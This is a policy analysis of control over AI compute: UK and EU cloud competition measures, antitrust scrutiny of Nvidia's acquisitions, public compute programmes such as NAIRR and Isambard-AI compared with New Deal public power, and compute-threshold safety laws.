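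The developer, not the data centre's owner, decides whether evaluators can access a model. OpenAI could refuse METR access to a model that runs on rented chips, and Microsoft or Oracle would normally have no say. Google develops models and owns data centres, so it controls both access and compute. Evaluators' dependence on permission is an obstacle to independent research, but it is therefore weak evidence that compute suppliers control that research.

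Some companies are becoming more open to outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October 2026 filing as a sign that the company will accept embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, even if its competitors don't. These evaluators could see far more than someone who tests a finished product from outside. But unless a law or a binding contract protects their access, the company can take it away.

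## What have competition authorities changed in cloud computing and AI supply?

Competition authorities in Britain and the European Union have made it cheaper for customers to leave the largest cloud companies. Britain relied on promises from Amazon and Microsoft, while the EU passed a law on switching. In December 2026 the European Commission also put both companies' cloud services under its strictest rules for digital platforms. None of these measures requires anyone to rent out AI chips. In the United States, the Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia uses acquisitions and its control over scarce chips to extend its power, but it had not brought a case by early December.

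### What keeps customers with one cloud company?

The authorities first concentrated on egress fees, which are charges for moving data out of a provider's systems. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, argue that these fees carry a high markup but rarely stop anyone from leaving. They cite a report for the European Commission that put the one-off cost of transferring data at less than 1% of a customer's yearly cloud spending. At that rate, a company that spends £1 million a year would pay at most £10,000 to take its data elsewhere. It would probably also run the old and new systems side by side for a while. If both cost the same and the overlap lasted three months, the company would pay an extra

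£1,000,000 × 3/12 = £250,000

That is at least 25 times the egress fee, and it doesn't include rewriting software or buying a second set of licences.

Egress fees matter more to a customer that uses two clouds at once, because it pays every time data moves between them. If the same company moved that much data every month, its fees could reach £120,000 a year.

Technical differences are a bigger obstacle to leaving, because customers build their software and train their staff around one cloud's own features and interfaces. The French provider OVHcloud told the British investigation that such barriers were "the most important obstacle to switching or multi-cloud" (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*).

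Discounts can also tie customers to a provider. In a committed-spend agreement, a customer gets lower prices in return for promising to meet a spending target. Suppose a customer buys services with a list price of £10 million and pays £9 million because it has met its target. If it moves £3 million of those services to a rival, it misses the target and pays the full £7 million for the rest. To save the customer any money, the rival has to charge less than £2 million, which is more than a third below the list price, although the original discount was only 10%. Cloud companies also run marketplaces for other companies' software, and Hogg and Bulla point out that customers get bigger discounts the more they buy there.

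Microsoft's software licensing raises the cost of using rival clouds. Many businesses run Microsoft's database and server software in the cloud, and Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of this software than it charges customers of its own cloud, Azure. This resembles a margin squeeze, because Microsoft sells an input to its own competitors.

### The British investigation

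Ofcom, the communications regulator, began studying the British cloud market in October 2022. A year later it referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can investigate a whole industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. The CMA made its final decision on 31 July 2025, according to its *Cloud services market investigation*. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

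An independent inquiry group within the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had up to 40% of British spending on general cloud services and held significant market power. If each had 35%, the two alone would contribute 2,450 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. The index for ownership of the world's AI compute is only about 1,150 to 1,330, so the British cloud market is much more concentrated.

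The inquiry group's evidence was mostly about those general services. The group found that partnerships with AI developers gave the largest cloud companies an advantage over smaller ones, but that AI had not yet materially affected competition, according to TVBEurope's *UK Competition and Markets Authority calls for increased competition in cloud market*.

The group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services under a 2024 law, although it could have imposed remedies itself. A company with that status must follow conduct requirements, binding rules that the CMA writes for it and can revise as technology changes. The group identified three areas for action: egress fees, the difficulty of making different clouds work together, and Microsoft's licensing. It did not include committed-spend discounts, although the law firm Mills & Reeve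 lists them among the commercial barriers to switching.

In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to start the recommended cloud investigations. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), AWS and Microsoft had offered to make several changes for British customers:

- Customers who switch would pay no egress fees for at least 180 days, even if they moved only one service. Microsoft had previously allowed 60 days and AWS 90.
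- Customers who use several clouds would pay no more than cost to move data between them.
- The two companies would connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.
- Customers and competitors would have a formal way to request the information and features they need to make different clouds work together.

The board argued mainly that the companies could change some of their terms immediately, whereas investigating a designation can take nine months and writing conduct requirements takes longer. It also cited the rapid development of AI and a government instruction to use its powers in ways that support economic growth. But it saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing and decided to investigate the company's business software for strategic market status.

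Kip Meek had chaired the inquiry group that recommended the designations, but he defended the decision, calling the board's approach "perfectly sensible and pragmatic", according to The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*.

Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) sets out the case against the decision. Without a strategic market status (SMS) designation, the CMA has no legal framework for enforcing the promises, and other companies have no formal right to take part. If the promises fail, the CMA will have to start a designation investigation from the beginning, when delay could do the most harm. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider that competes with AWS and Microsoft, also warned that voluntary commitments are difficult to enforce.

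This criticism applies less to egress fees than to the other promises. Both companies agreed to write their egress terms into customers' contracts, so a customer could sue a provider that broke them. The promises to build connections and consider requests from competitors depend much more on goodwill, and on the companies' belief that the CMA might still designate them.

The CMA published its six-month review in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, reports that both companies had dropped switching fees, begun connecting their data centres to competitors', and offered AI tools to help customers move. But the CMA still wanted customers to be able to manage logins and permissions across several clouds more easily, and to move whole systems between providers without extra work. In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on both problems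 (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation.

On the day of the review, the CMA also proposed designating Microsoft in business software, including Windows, Office, server software and databases. Microsoft disagreed, saying its products were open and worked with other companies' products. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. One of the CMA's first priorities would be the price of Microsoft's software on rival clouds, so the longest-running British complaint could lead to a binding rule more than four years after Ofcom started its study.

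### Has the industry captured the British regulator?

In 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The CMA blocked no mergers that year. Macfarlanes reports that the CMA's digital markets unit had shrunk to about 60 people, despite a plan to expand it to 200, and suggests that ministerial pressure may have contributed to the CMA's preference for negotiated solutions. The CMA had also accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google on their app stores. The inquiry group had wanted the CMA to consider designating two companies, and only Amazon avoided a formal investigation.

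Gurr recused himself from the March decision, and Justin Basini, the board's senior independent director, chaired the discussion. That prevented the most direct conflict of interest, but a chair can also influence an agency's priorities outside a particular meeting. Kirkwood reports that critics also worried about Gurr's general approach to enforcement.

Several CMA decisions don't fit the persistent favouritism of a captured regulator. Its inquiry group made its findings against Amazon after Gurr's appointment. In October 2025 the CMA designated both Apple and Google, and a year later it proposed designating Microsoft.

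The pressure on the CMA came from an elected government, which may reasonably put growth ahead of strict enforcement and which published its instruction. The case for corporate capture would be stronger if a cloud company had drafted the instruction, as AT&T drafted the Defense Secretary's letter in 1953, or if officials had softened it because they depended on that company's services.

The largest cloud providers have opportunities to exert such influence. AWS and Microsoft appear to be the largest cloud suppliers to the British public sector, and Microsoft has a five-year agreement to supply it with discounted software and cloud services. Smaller cloud companies told the CMA that the largest providers had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants. The smaller companies have an interest in the outcome, though, and access alone does not show that anyone changed a decision. The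 public evidence is more consistent with the CMA deferring to the government's growth policy than with Amazon controlling the CMA.

### What do the European rules require?

The EU started with the Data Act, which covers all cloud providers. It limits what they can charge a departing customer to the cost of the switch, and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. It also bars providers from creating technical, contractual or organisational obstacles to leaving.

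The law seems to have had effects outside Europe and well before the full ban. According to *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, part of the CMA's report, Google announced free data transfers for departing customers worldwide on 11 January 2024, and AWS and Microsoft followed in March. Hogg and Bulla attribute these offers partly to the coming European rules and partly to pressure from the FTC. They also complain that the offers required customers to leave completely within a short period, which few large businesses do. The British commitments of March 2026 relaxed both conditions for British customers only.

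The Data Act does little about companies that bundle cloud services with other products, but the Digital Markets Act (DMA) might do more. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. A service normally qualifies if its owner is large enough and it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Cloud services had not qualified because providers sell them mostly through contracts with organisations. For example, a bank may serve millions of people through AWS, but it is unclear how many of them count as AWS's users.

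The Commission can also designate a company by examining its position in the market. It opened investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025 and designated both on 8 December 2026. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that the Commission found the two had held strong positions for nearly two decades and that their proprietary technology made it hard to leave. The Commission thought heavy investment in AI was reinforcing these advantages.

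Two of the DMA's duties fit cloud computing fairly well. A gatekeeper must not restrict users from switching between software services they reach through its platform, which could help a customer who wants to run a competitor's database on Azure. It must also let users transfer their data continuously and in real time, so a customer could keep an up-to-date copy with another provider.

Few of the other duties suit cloud services, because lawmakers wrote them mainly with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind. The biggest gap is interoperability, the ability of different companies' systems to work together. The DMA has interoperability rules for operating systems and messaging services, but the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, acknowledged that they do not yet apply to cloud computing. The Commission is considering whether to extend them, according to The News International's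 *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026). A separate investigation into how well the DMA suits cloud markets is due to finish around May 2027.

| | British commitments | Data Act | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Amazon and Microsoft | Cloud providers generally | Amazon and Microsoft, for cloud |
| Main benefit to customers | Free switching for at least 180 days and cheaper transfers between clouds | No switching charges and fewer obstacles to leaving | Continuous access to data and freedom to switch software |
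| Enforcement | Customers' contracts for egress terms, otherwise voluntary | National authorities | European Commission, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Timing | From March 2026 | Charges end on 12 January 2027 | Compliance due by June 2027 |

Comparing Britain with the EU will be a useful test, because AWS and Microsoft face binding duties in the EU and mostly voluntary ones in Britain. If customers in the EU start switching much more often than those in Britain, the case for designation will look stronger. The comparison won't be clean, because the two companies have promised to extend some European standards to Britain.

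### Can merger review stop Nvidia from extending its power?

Cloud rules do not cover chip design, which is much more concentrated than cloud computing. Authorities are examining chip design mostly through Nvidia's acquisitions. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

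The foreclosure concern is that Nvidia would own a platform its competitors' customers depend on, and could make models on it easier to find or run if they worked well with Nvidia's chips. Developers would then have another reason to avoid chips from AMD or Google. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate, warning that Europe could replace its dependence on a few companies' models with dependence on one company's chips.

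Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep working with other chip and cloud companies. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep the platform popular, because wider use of open models increases demand for chips. A model-sharing website is also easier to duplicate than a telephone network, since anyone can copy an open-weight model and host it elsewhere. Persuading developers to move would be harder for a competitor than copying the site.

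The U.S. Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would give it control of an important distribution point for AI, Reuters reported in October. According to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of the same Reuters report, officials are also looking at Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, which helps customers use AI chips more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers. They have asked about a licensing deal with the chip start-up Groq, and whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors. The investigation began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. Such inquiries often take years, and many end without a case.

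The European Commission must first determine whether it has the right to review Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. It normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. Hugging Face has annual revenue of about $150 million worldwide. Nvidia agreed to pay roughly 86 times that amount, which suggests that it values the company mostly for its future sales or its position among developers, neither of which the turnover test measures.

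Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai fell below the same threshold, but the Commission reviewed it at the request of Italy's competition authority and approved it in December 2024. Despite the approval, Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review the deal, and an EU court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. The case probably matters to Nvidia mainly because of future deals. If Nvidia wins, the Commission could find it harder to review purchases of small but important AI companies, including Hugging Face. If Nvidia loses, the Commission could still review purchases below the threshold, but only when a national authority asks it to.

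### What has changed for customers and developers?

For ordinary cloud customers, leaving a provider has become cheaper, and using two providers should too. The example company, which spends £1 million a year, would save up to £10,000 from free switching but would still pay for the £250,000 overlap. The CMA said in March that it was not yet clear how much the changes would increase customers' choice. Microsoft's licensing prices, which the inquiry group considered one of the main problems, were still under investigation in December.

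The benefits may also be uneven, because the first direct connections link AWS, Microsoft and Google to one another. Smaller cloud companies can ask for the same connections, but neither AWS nor Microsoft has promised to agree. Until they do, a customer who wants a second provider may find it easiest to choose another of the three largest.

These changes do little for a developer that wants to train a frontier model. Egress fees are tiny compared with the cost of training. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 3,000 gigabytes, so if a cloud company charged 10 cents a gigabyte, moving it would cost $300. At the same rate, moving 3 million gigabytes of training data would cost $300,000, which is what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about every four minutes once it has all the computing capacity it ordered.

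A developer training a large AI model needs many chips in one place, and no European or British rule requires a cloud company to supply them. The right to leave a provider does little to help that developer when every other provider is full. Telecom unbundling, by contrast, required owners to rent out the scarce part of their networks.

Access to large clusters has widened in other ways, mostly for well-funded companies. OpenAI negotiated an end to Microsoft's exclusive terms. Hogg and Bulla point to the growth of specialised AI cloud companies and to Meta and SpaceX, which have begun selling computing capacity to outsiders. High prices during a shortage explain these changes better than competition policy does, although the possibility of an investigation may have made some suppliers more willing to relax their terms.

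The Justice Department's questions about how Nvidia allocates its chips are more relevant to access than any of the other cases. If Nvidia reserves more chips for customers who buy its other products, it influences which cloud companies can build large clusters. Ending that practice could help smaller cloud companies and makers of rival networking equipment, but it would not increase the number of chips.

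## Can publicly owned compute provide an independent alternative?

A government can also compete with private infrastructure owners by supplying the service itself. The United States began doing this with electricity in the 1930s, and public money brought power to millions of farms that private companies had left unconnected. Public compute programmes now help researchers who could not otherwise use modern AI chips, but the programmes are far too small to train frontier models. Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI supercomputer, has about 0.3% of the computing capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Public programmes also buy most of their chips from Nvidia, and some rely on free services from the large cloud companies.

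### What did public power achieve?

In 1935 only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power line. Farms were far apart, so a private company that built a mile of line might gain only two or three customers. The federal government responded in two ways. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public corporation that Congress created in 1933, built dams and sold their electricity, giving priority to towns and cooperatives. The Rural Electrification Administration (REA), founded in 1935, mostly lent money. Farmers formed cooperatives, typically paying $5 each to join, and the cooperatives borrowed from the REA at low interest to build lines that their members owned.

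Franklin Roosevelt had suggested another use for public power during his 1932 election campaign. Public power plants would be "a national yardstick to prevent extortion against the public". A regulator finds it hard to tell whether a monopoly's costs are necessary, but a public supplier doing similar work gives it something to compare them with. The TVA's first household tariff charged 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 each month and 2 cents for the next 150. A household that used 200 therefore paid

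50 × 3 + 150 × 2 = 450 cents

or 2.25 cents each. The national average was about 5.5 cents, although the typical household used much less electricity and would have paid the TVA 3 cents.

Private companies called the comparison unfair. The TVA could borrow more cheaply and paid less tax, and its dams also controlled floods and helped shipping, so the cost of its electricity depended on how accountants divided the cost of the dams. Suppose a dam cost $100 million. If accountants charged $40 million to flood control and shipping, electricity customers had to cover $60 million. If they charged only $20 million, customers had to cover $80 million, a third more. A low TVA price therefore didn't prove that private companies were overcharging. Neighbouring companies cut their prices, but prices were falling across the country at the time.

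The share of farms with electricity reached about 30% in 1940, more than three-quarters in 1950 and over 90% by the mid-1950s. The REA was not responsible for all of this growth, because farm incomes rose during the war and private companies also connected many farms. Some companies built "spite lines" to the most profitable farms in areas where a cooperative was forming, which left the cooperative with the farms that were more expensive to serve.

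*Flip the Switch* (Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback, 2015) compares changes within counties during the 1930s and finds that Rural Electrification Administration loans raised crop output and helped keep farmland values from falling, but had much smaller effects outside agriculture. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini, 2020) finds that rural counties with early access to electricity grew faster for decades. It covers electricity from any supplier, so it is better evidence for the benefits of electrification than for those of public ownership.

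*Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (2014), by Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti, compares the Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA) region with places where politicians had proposed similar authorities that Congress never approved. Manufacturing jobs in the TVA's region kept growing after the federal subsidies ended, while the early gains in farm employment disappeared. Losses elsewhere offset the extra productivity from factories clustering in the Tennessee Valley, so part of the benefit came at the expense of other regions. The TVA also built roads and improved the river, so the study cannot isolate the effect of cheap electricity.

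Public generation did not help a town that couldn't get the power delivered. Some of the towns in the Otter Tail case wanted to buy electricity from federal dams, but Otter Tail owned the lines and refused to carry it. The rural cooperatives avoided part of this problem because they owned their local lines.

### The American programmes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American public compute programme. The NSF, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. It owns no large computer of its own. Instead, it gives researchers time on existing university and government machines, along with cloud credits and other services that companies donate. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, list five systems with Nvidia chips of the H100 generation:

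456 + 136 + 80 + 608 + 80 = 1,360 chips

Even this total overstates what NAIRR can hand out, since these machines also serve other research.

In 2024, *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, estimated the programme's capacity at about 5,000 H100-equivalents. Summit, an ageing supercomputer due to close that October, provided 87.5% of this capacity. The other systems together provided the equivalent of about 625 H100s.

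Researchers apply with a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers assess it, and a committee then matches successful projects with machines for up to 12 months. According to *NAIRR Program*, from Argonne National Laboratory's computing centre (ALCF), universities, non-profits and public agencies in the United States can apply, as can start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Users must make their research products openly available.

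NAIRR's public budget for the 2026 fiscal year is $30 million, according to a University of Colorado summary of federal spending. The task force that designed the programme had recommended $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, so the 2026 budget is only about 7% of the recommended annual amount. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports a separate $35 million over five years for a new operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center runs with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* explains that this award pays for coordination and support but not for new machines. A bill to establish NAIRR in law had passed a House committee by June 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026).

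California's programme, CalCompute, exists only in law and has no chips, users or hardware supplier. The statute, published by Counsel Stack, calls for a cloud platform that is "fully owned and hosted", preferably within the University of California. A 14-member consortium must first recommend how to build, fund and govern it, in a report due by 1 January 2027. But these provisions take effect only when the legislature provides money. In March 2026 the advocacy group California Compute listed both the funding and the appointment of consortium members as pending. The California State Budget's *General Government and Statewide Issues*, a summary of spending for 2026–27, includes $1 million to expand an AI assistant for state employees but lists nothing for CalCompute, though it may leave out smaller items.

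### Europe, Britain and India

The European Union shares the cost of supercomputers with its member countries through EuroHPC, a joint body that also divides up the computing time. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing an H100-generation processor. EuroHPC paid half the cost and the German federal and state governments paid the rest. Each side allocates computing time in proportion to its contribution.

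By October 2025 EuroHPC had also chosen 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups, small companies and researchers access to a supercomputer and technical help. Applicants choose an access route based on the size of their project. One of the faster routes offers up to 50,000 chip-hours over three months, enough to run about 23 chips continuously. In 2025 the European Commission set out a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five much larger "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. These would be partnerships with private investors, who would provide much of the money.

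Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol and a smaller machine, Dawn, in Cambridge. Isambard-AI, built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, cost £225 million and has about 5,400 GH200 chips. Dawn uses about 1,000 Intel chips in Dell servers. Academics and smaller companies compete for free computing time through the research funding agency, UK Research and Innovation. The government's AI Security Institute has priority access. The government said in January 2025 that it would expand the programme's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

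India's AI Mission pays private companies to provide compute instead of owning it. In 2024 the government approved about 10,400 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) for the mission over five years, with a little under half for computing. By late 2025 private cloud companies had made more than 38,000 chips available through it. Start-ups, universities and public bodies apply through a government portal and pay a subsidised price that averages about 65 rupees an hour, or less than a dollar. The government also selects companies to build Indian models, and it gave one of them, Sarvam AI, 4,096 H100s for six months. That is a much larger share of the national pool than most academic programmes would give a single project.

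### How large are these programmes?

Isambard-AI's chips are about as fast as H100s, so its chip count can be compared directly with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025:

5,400 ÷ 1,740,000 ≈ 0.31%

Because the estimate for OpenAI is uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.25% to 0.43%. The same calculation for the other programmes, counting every chip as one H100, gives:

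| Facility or programme | AI chips | Compared with OpenAI's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's newest university systems | 1,360 | 0.08% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.31% |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| India's AI Mission | 38,000 | 2.2% |
| One planned European gigafactory | 100,000 | 5.7% |

The Indian figure is less reliable because the programme includes many types of chip, some much slower than an H100. A gigafactory would probably use newer chips, which could at least double its percentage. But if OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, Isambard-AI's percentage would fall to 0.08% by the end of the year.

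A training run of Grok 4's size, at nearly 20 million chip-days, would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about ten years. The final run of DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 116,000 chip-days, on a similar type of chip:

116,000 ÷ 5,400 ≈ 21 days

Isambard-AI could train a model that was strong two years ago in about three weeks, if no one else used it. A university team would also need the skills and preliminary experiments that went into DeepSeek's run.

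Few researchers get anything close to a whole machine. Bruch reports that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. If each had access for one year, about 360 were active at any time, and dividing the 1,360 newest chips equally would give each fewer than four. Demand also exceeds supply in Australia, where scientists in all fields asked for nearly three times the computing time available in the main national competition, according to the Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*.

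Four chips are still enough for a lot of useful work, including the billion-parameter training run that Khandelwal and colleagues tested. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) lists projects in Utah that test compressed language models for bias, look for signs of misalignment in large models, and train a model to help diagnose blood disorders. Larger awards let researchers adapt open-weight models or examine how they work. Even with these awards, such work is getting harder as the models grow. Holding Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 38 H100s, almost half of the newest chips that NAIRR lists at Purdue University.

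Public compute does not enable universities to do research that depends on repeating frontier training, such as training several versions of a frontier model on different data to find out which data caused a dangerous behaviour. It also does not give them access to closed models.

### Does the money go back to the same companies?

Sastry and colleagues warn that spending public money on cloud credits can strengthen the dominant companies, and the same is true of chips. All five of NAIRR's newest systems use Nvidia chips, as do JUPITER and Isambard-AI. Utah is setting up a public AI supercomputer with 264 Nvidia chips, and Atkins and colleagues list HPE and Nvidia as both partners in the $50 million project and suppliers to it.

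Public programs depend more directly on companies when they rely on donated services. When the NAIRR pilot had made about 340 awards, UIDP, an association that links universities and companies, put industry's in-kind contributions at $80 million a year, compared with $30 million from the NSF. Companies may value their own services at list prices, so the real contribution was probably smaller. Donors can also stop giving. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services from Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause", while Microsoft's was still available. Researchers who needed a paused service would have had to find another, but the pause would not have affected those using university machines.

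Owning its machines gives a public programme some independence, even when it buys them from Nvidia. A supplier can refuse further sales or raise its prices, but it cannot easily take back machines it has already sold. The TVA was more independent still, because it built its own dams and could use them for decades.

Programmes can also buy chips from different suppliers. Dawn uses Intel chips, and LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, uses AMD's. NAIRR offers access to specialised AI chips from smaller companies such as Cerebras. This gives Nvidia's rivals customers and lets researchers learn to use their products, but software has to be adapted to each type of chip.

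None of these programmes yet provides a benchmark for private prices, because most give computing time away and India subsidises it. A public owner could publish its full cost instead. Utah's budget gives a rough idea of how that would work. If its 264 chips ran without interruption for five years, the cost per chip-hour would be

$50,000,000 ÷ (264 × 5 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $4.30

Some of the money pays for training and support, and the chips will sometimes be idle, so the figure depends on accounting choices, as the TVA's did. If the accounts were clearer, a university could use the figure to judge a cloud company's quote.

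KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, at what they call a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions". The University of California is considering something similar, but in the same week it announced another deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT. A credible public option may get colleges a better price even if they keep buying from companies.

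### Who decides who gets the chips?

Under public ownership, a government rather than a company decides who gets access to compute. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that every remedy for concentrated compute "relocates capture risk rather than escaping it". With public compute, the risk lies in the rules for allocating computing time and in contracts that favour a domestic company the government wants to promote.

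Governments change what they ask these programmes to do. In 2024 the NAIRR pilot emphasised research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. By 2026 its priorities still included interpretability, security and trust, but also automation and faster scientific discovery. An official of the new operations centre described the programme as aligned with the White House's Genesis Mission for AI-driven science. An elected government may reasonably set such priorities, but its power to do so is a greater danger to projects that might embarrass it or a company it favours.

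NAIRR's matching committee also includes a representative of every organisation that provides resources, including the companies. The companies could learn what independent researchers are planning to study, or steer projects towards their own products. To guard against this, NAIRR has outside reviewers judge proposals before the committee matches them with machines, and it lets applicants who want only government-funded resources hide their proposals from the companies. There is no public evidence that a company has used the committee to block a project. But researchers who need a company's cloud are the most exposed to that company's influence, and they cannot hide their proposals.

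Letting users help write the rules might reduce political interference. Garrido-Merchán draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without private ownership or central control. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to let the people affected by the rules help change them, and to make those who monitor the resource accountable to its users. NAIRR's operations centre is to set up a user forum, where users can complain but not vote. CalCompute's consortium would reserve seats for universities, labour organisations and public-interest groups, but the law dissolves it as soon as it delivers its report, and nothing guarantees these groups a say in running the finished system.

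### Can governments keep up?

Public buyers often fund a supercomputer as a single large project, and they can lose its capacity when the machine reaches the end of its life, as happened with Summit. NAIRR's January 2026 list still included 472 Nvidia V100s, which first went on sale in 2017. Old chips are fine for teaching and small experiments, but they use more electricity than newer ones for the same work and have too little memory for many new models.

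Buying chips every year would help, but researchers would have less computing power at first. Suppose a government can spend 100 on chips immediately or 20 a year for five years, and each year the same money buys 30% more computing power. The yearly purchases would add 20, 26, 34, 44 and 57 units of computing power, for a total of 181 by the fifth year, which is 81% more than the single purchase provides. But researchers would have less to work with until the fourth year, and over all five years the single purchase would supply about 11% more computing. The main advantage of yearly purchases is that they avoid a sudden collapse in capacity when all the chips become obsolete together.

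Scale is harder to fix. Countries could pool their money, as European governments do at the physics laboratory CERN, and EuroHPC already does this on a smaller scale. Connecting the existing machines would not be enough. JUPITER, Isambard-AI and NAIRR's newest systems together have about 31,000 chips, and a run of Grok 4's size would occupy all of them for about 21 months, even if distance didn't slow them down. That is more than twice the longest run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile.

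A gigafactory with 100,000 H100s in one place could finish the run in about six and a half months, or sooner with newer chips, so it could train a model as large as the biggest of 2025. But if the final run were only about a tenth of the computing, as at OpenAI, the whole effort would occupy the gigafactory for more than five years. Pooling also creates a political problem, because one country has to host the machine and the others have to trust it not to cut off their access.

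### Releasing the results

A public programme can reduce dependence on OpenAI without matching it. If one publicly funded team trains a model and releases it, thousands of others can use it without repeating the work. In 2022 the BigScience collaboration released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters trained on a French public supercomputer. In 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, which they trained on the public supercomputer Alps. They published its training data and methods along with its parameters, so outsiders can investigate how the data shaped the model, which is impossible with most commercial models. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which implies around 6 × 10²⁴ operations of training compute, about one-eightieth of what Grok 4 used.

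Lovén argues that open release and public compute depend on each other. If a government funds compute but lets users keep their models closed, the people who allocate the compute become the new gatekeepers. Without public compute, only the owners of large clusters can examine open models thoroughly. NAIRR addresses the first concern by requiring users to publish their results, but its small awards limit how well it can address the second.

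An openness rule may put off start-ups that want to sell what they build, and it lets large companies use publicly funded work for free. These drawbacks are easier to accept for research meant to check companies' claims, because other people must be able to inspect that work. Open models also keep their value after the chips that trained them are obsolete, so they are a better use of a small public budget than trying to own as much compute as a hyperscaler.

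## Do limits on access to compute give the largest companies control of the rules?

Most legal limits on training compute in force by December 2026 apply only to the largest developers and require them to provide information rather than get permission, so they give those companies little protection from new competitors. American export rules are different because they can keep the best chips from the Chinese developers that make the leading open-weight models. Critics also see a risk of capture in an industry proposal. In September 2026, the heads of four leading developers publicly supported slowing AI development together, which might require an antitrust exemption. No such exemption had become law by early December.

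### What do the limits require?

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of a model above this compute threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose this risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing it.

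California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish basic safety information about new models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold from January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

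Few companies can afford to cross the Californian line. With H100 chips running at 30% of their listed speed, a run of that size takes

10²⁶ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 94 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is roughly $280 million for the final run alone. But training compute is an imperfect guide to capability. On the same assumptions, the final run of DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold, and the model still outperformed GPT-4.

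Under customer checks, cloud companies would do some of the monitoring. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that they verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. A drawback of also covering domestic customers is that Google and Amazon would have a legal reason to collect information about developers that compete with them.

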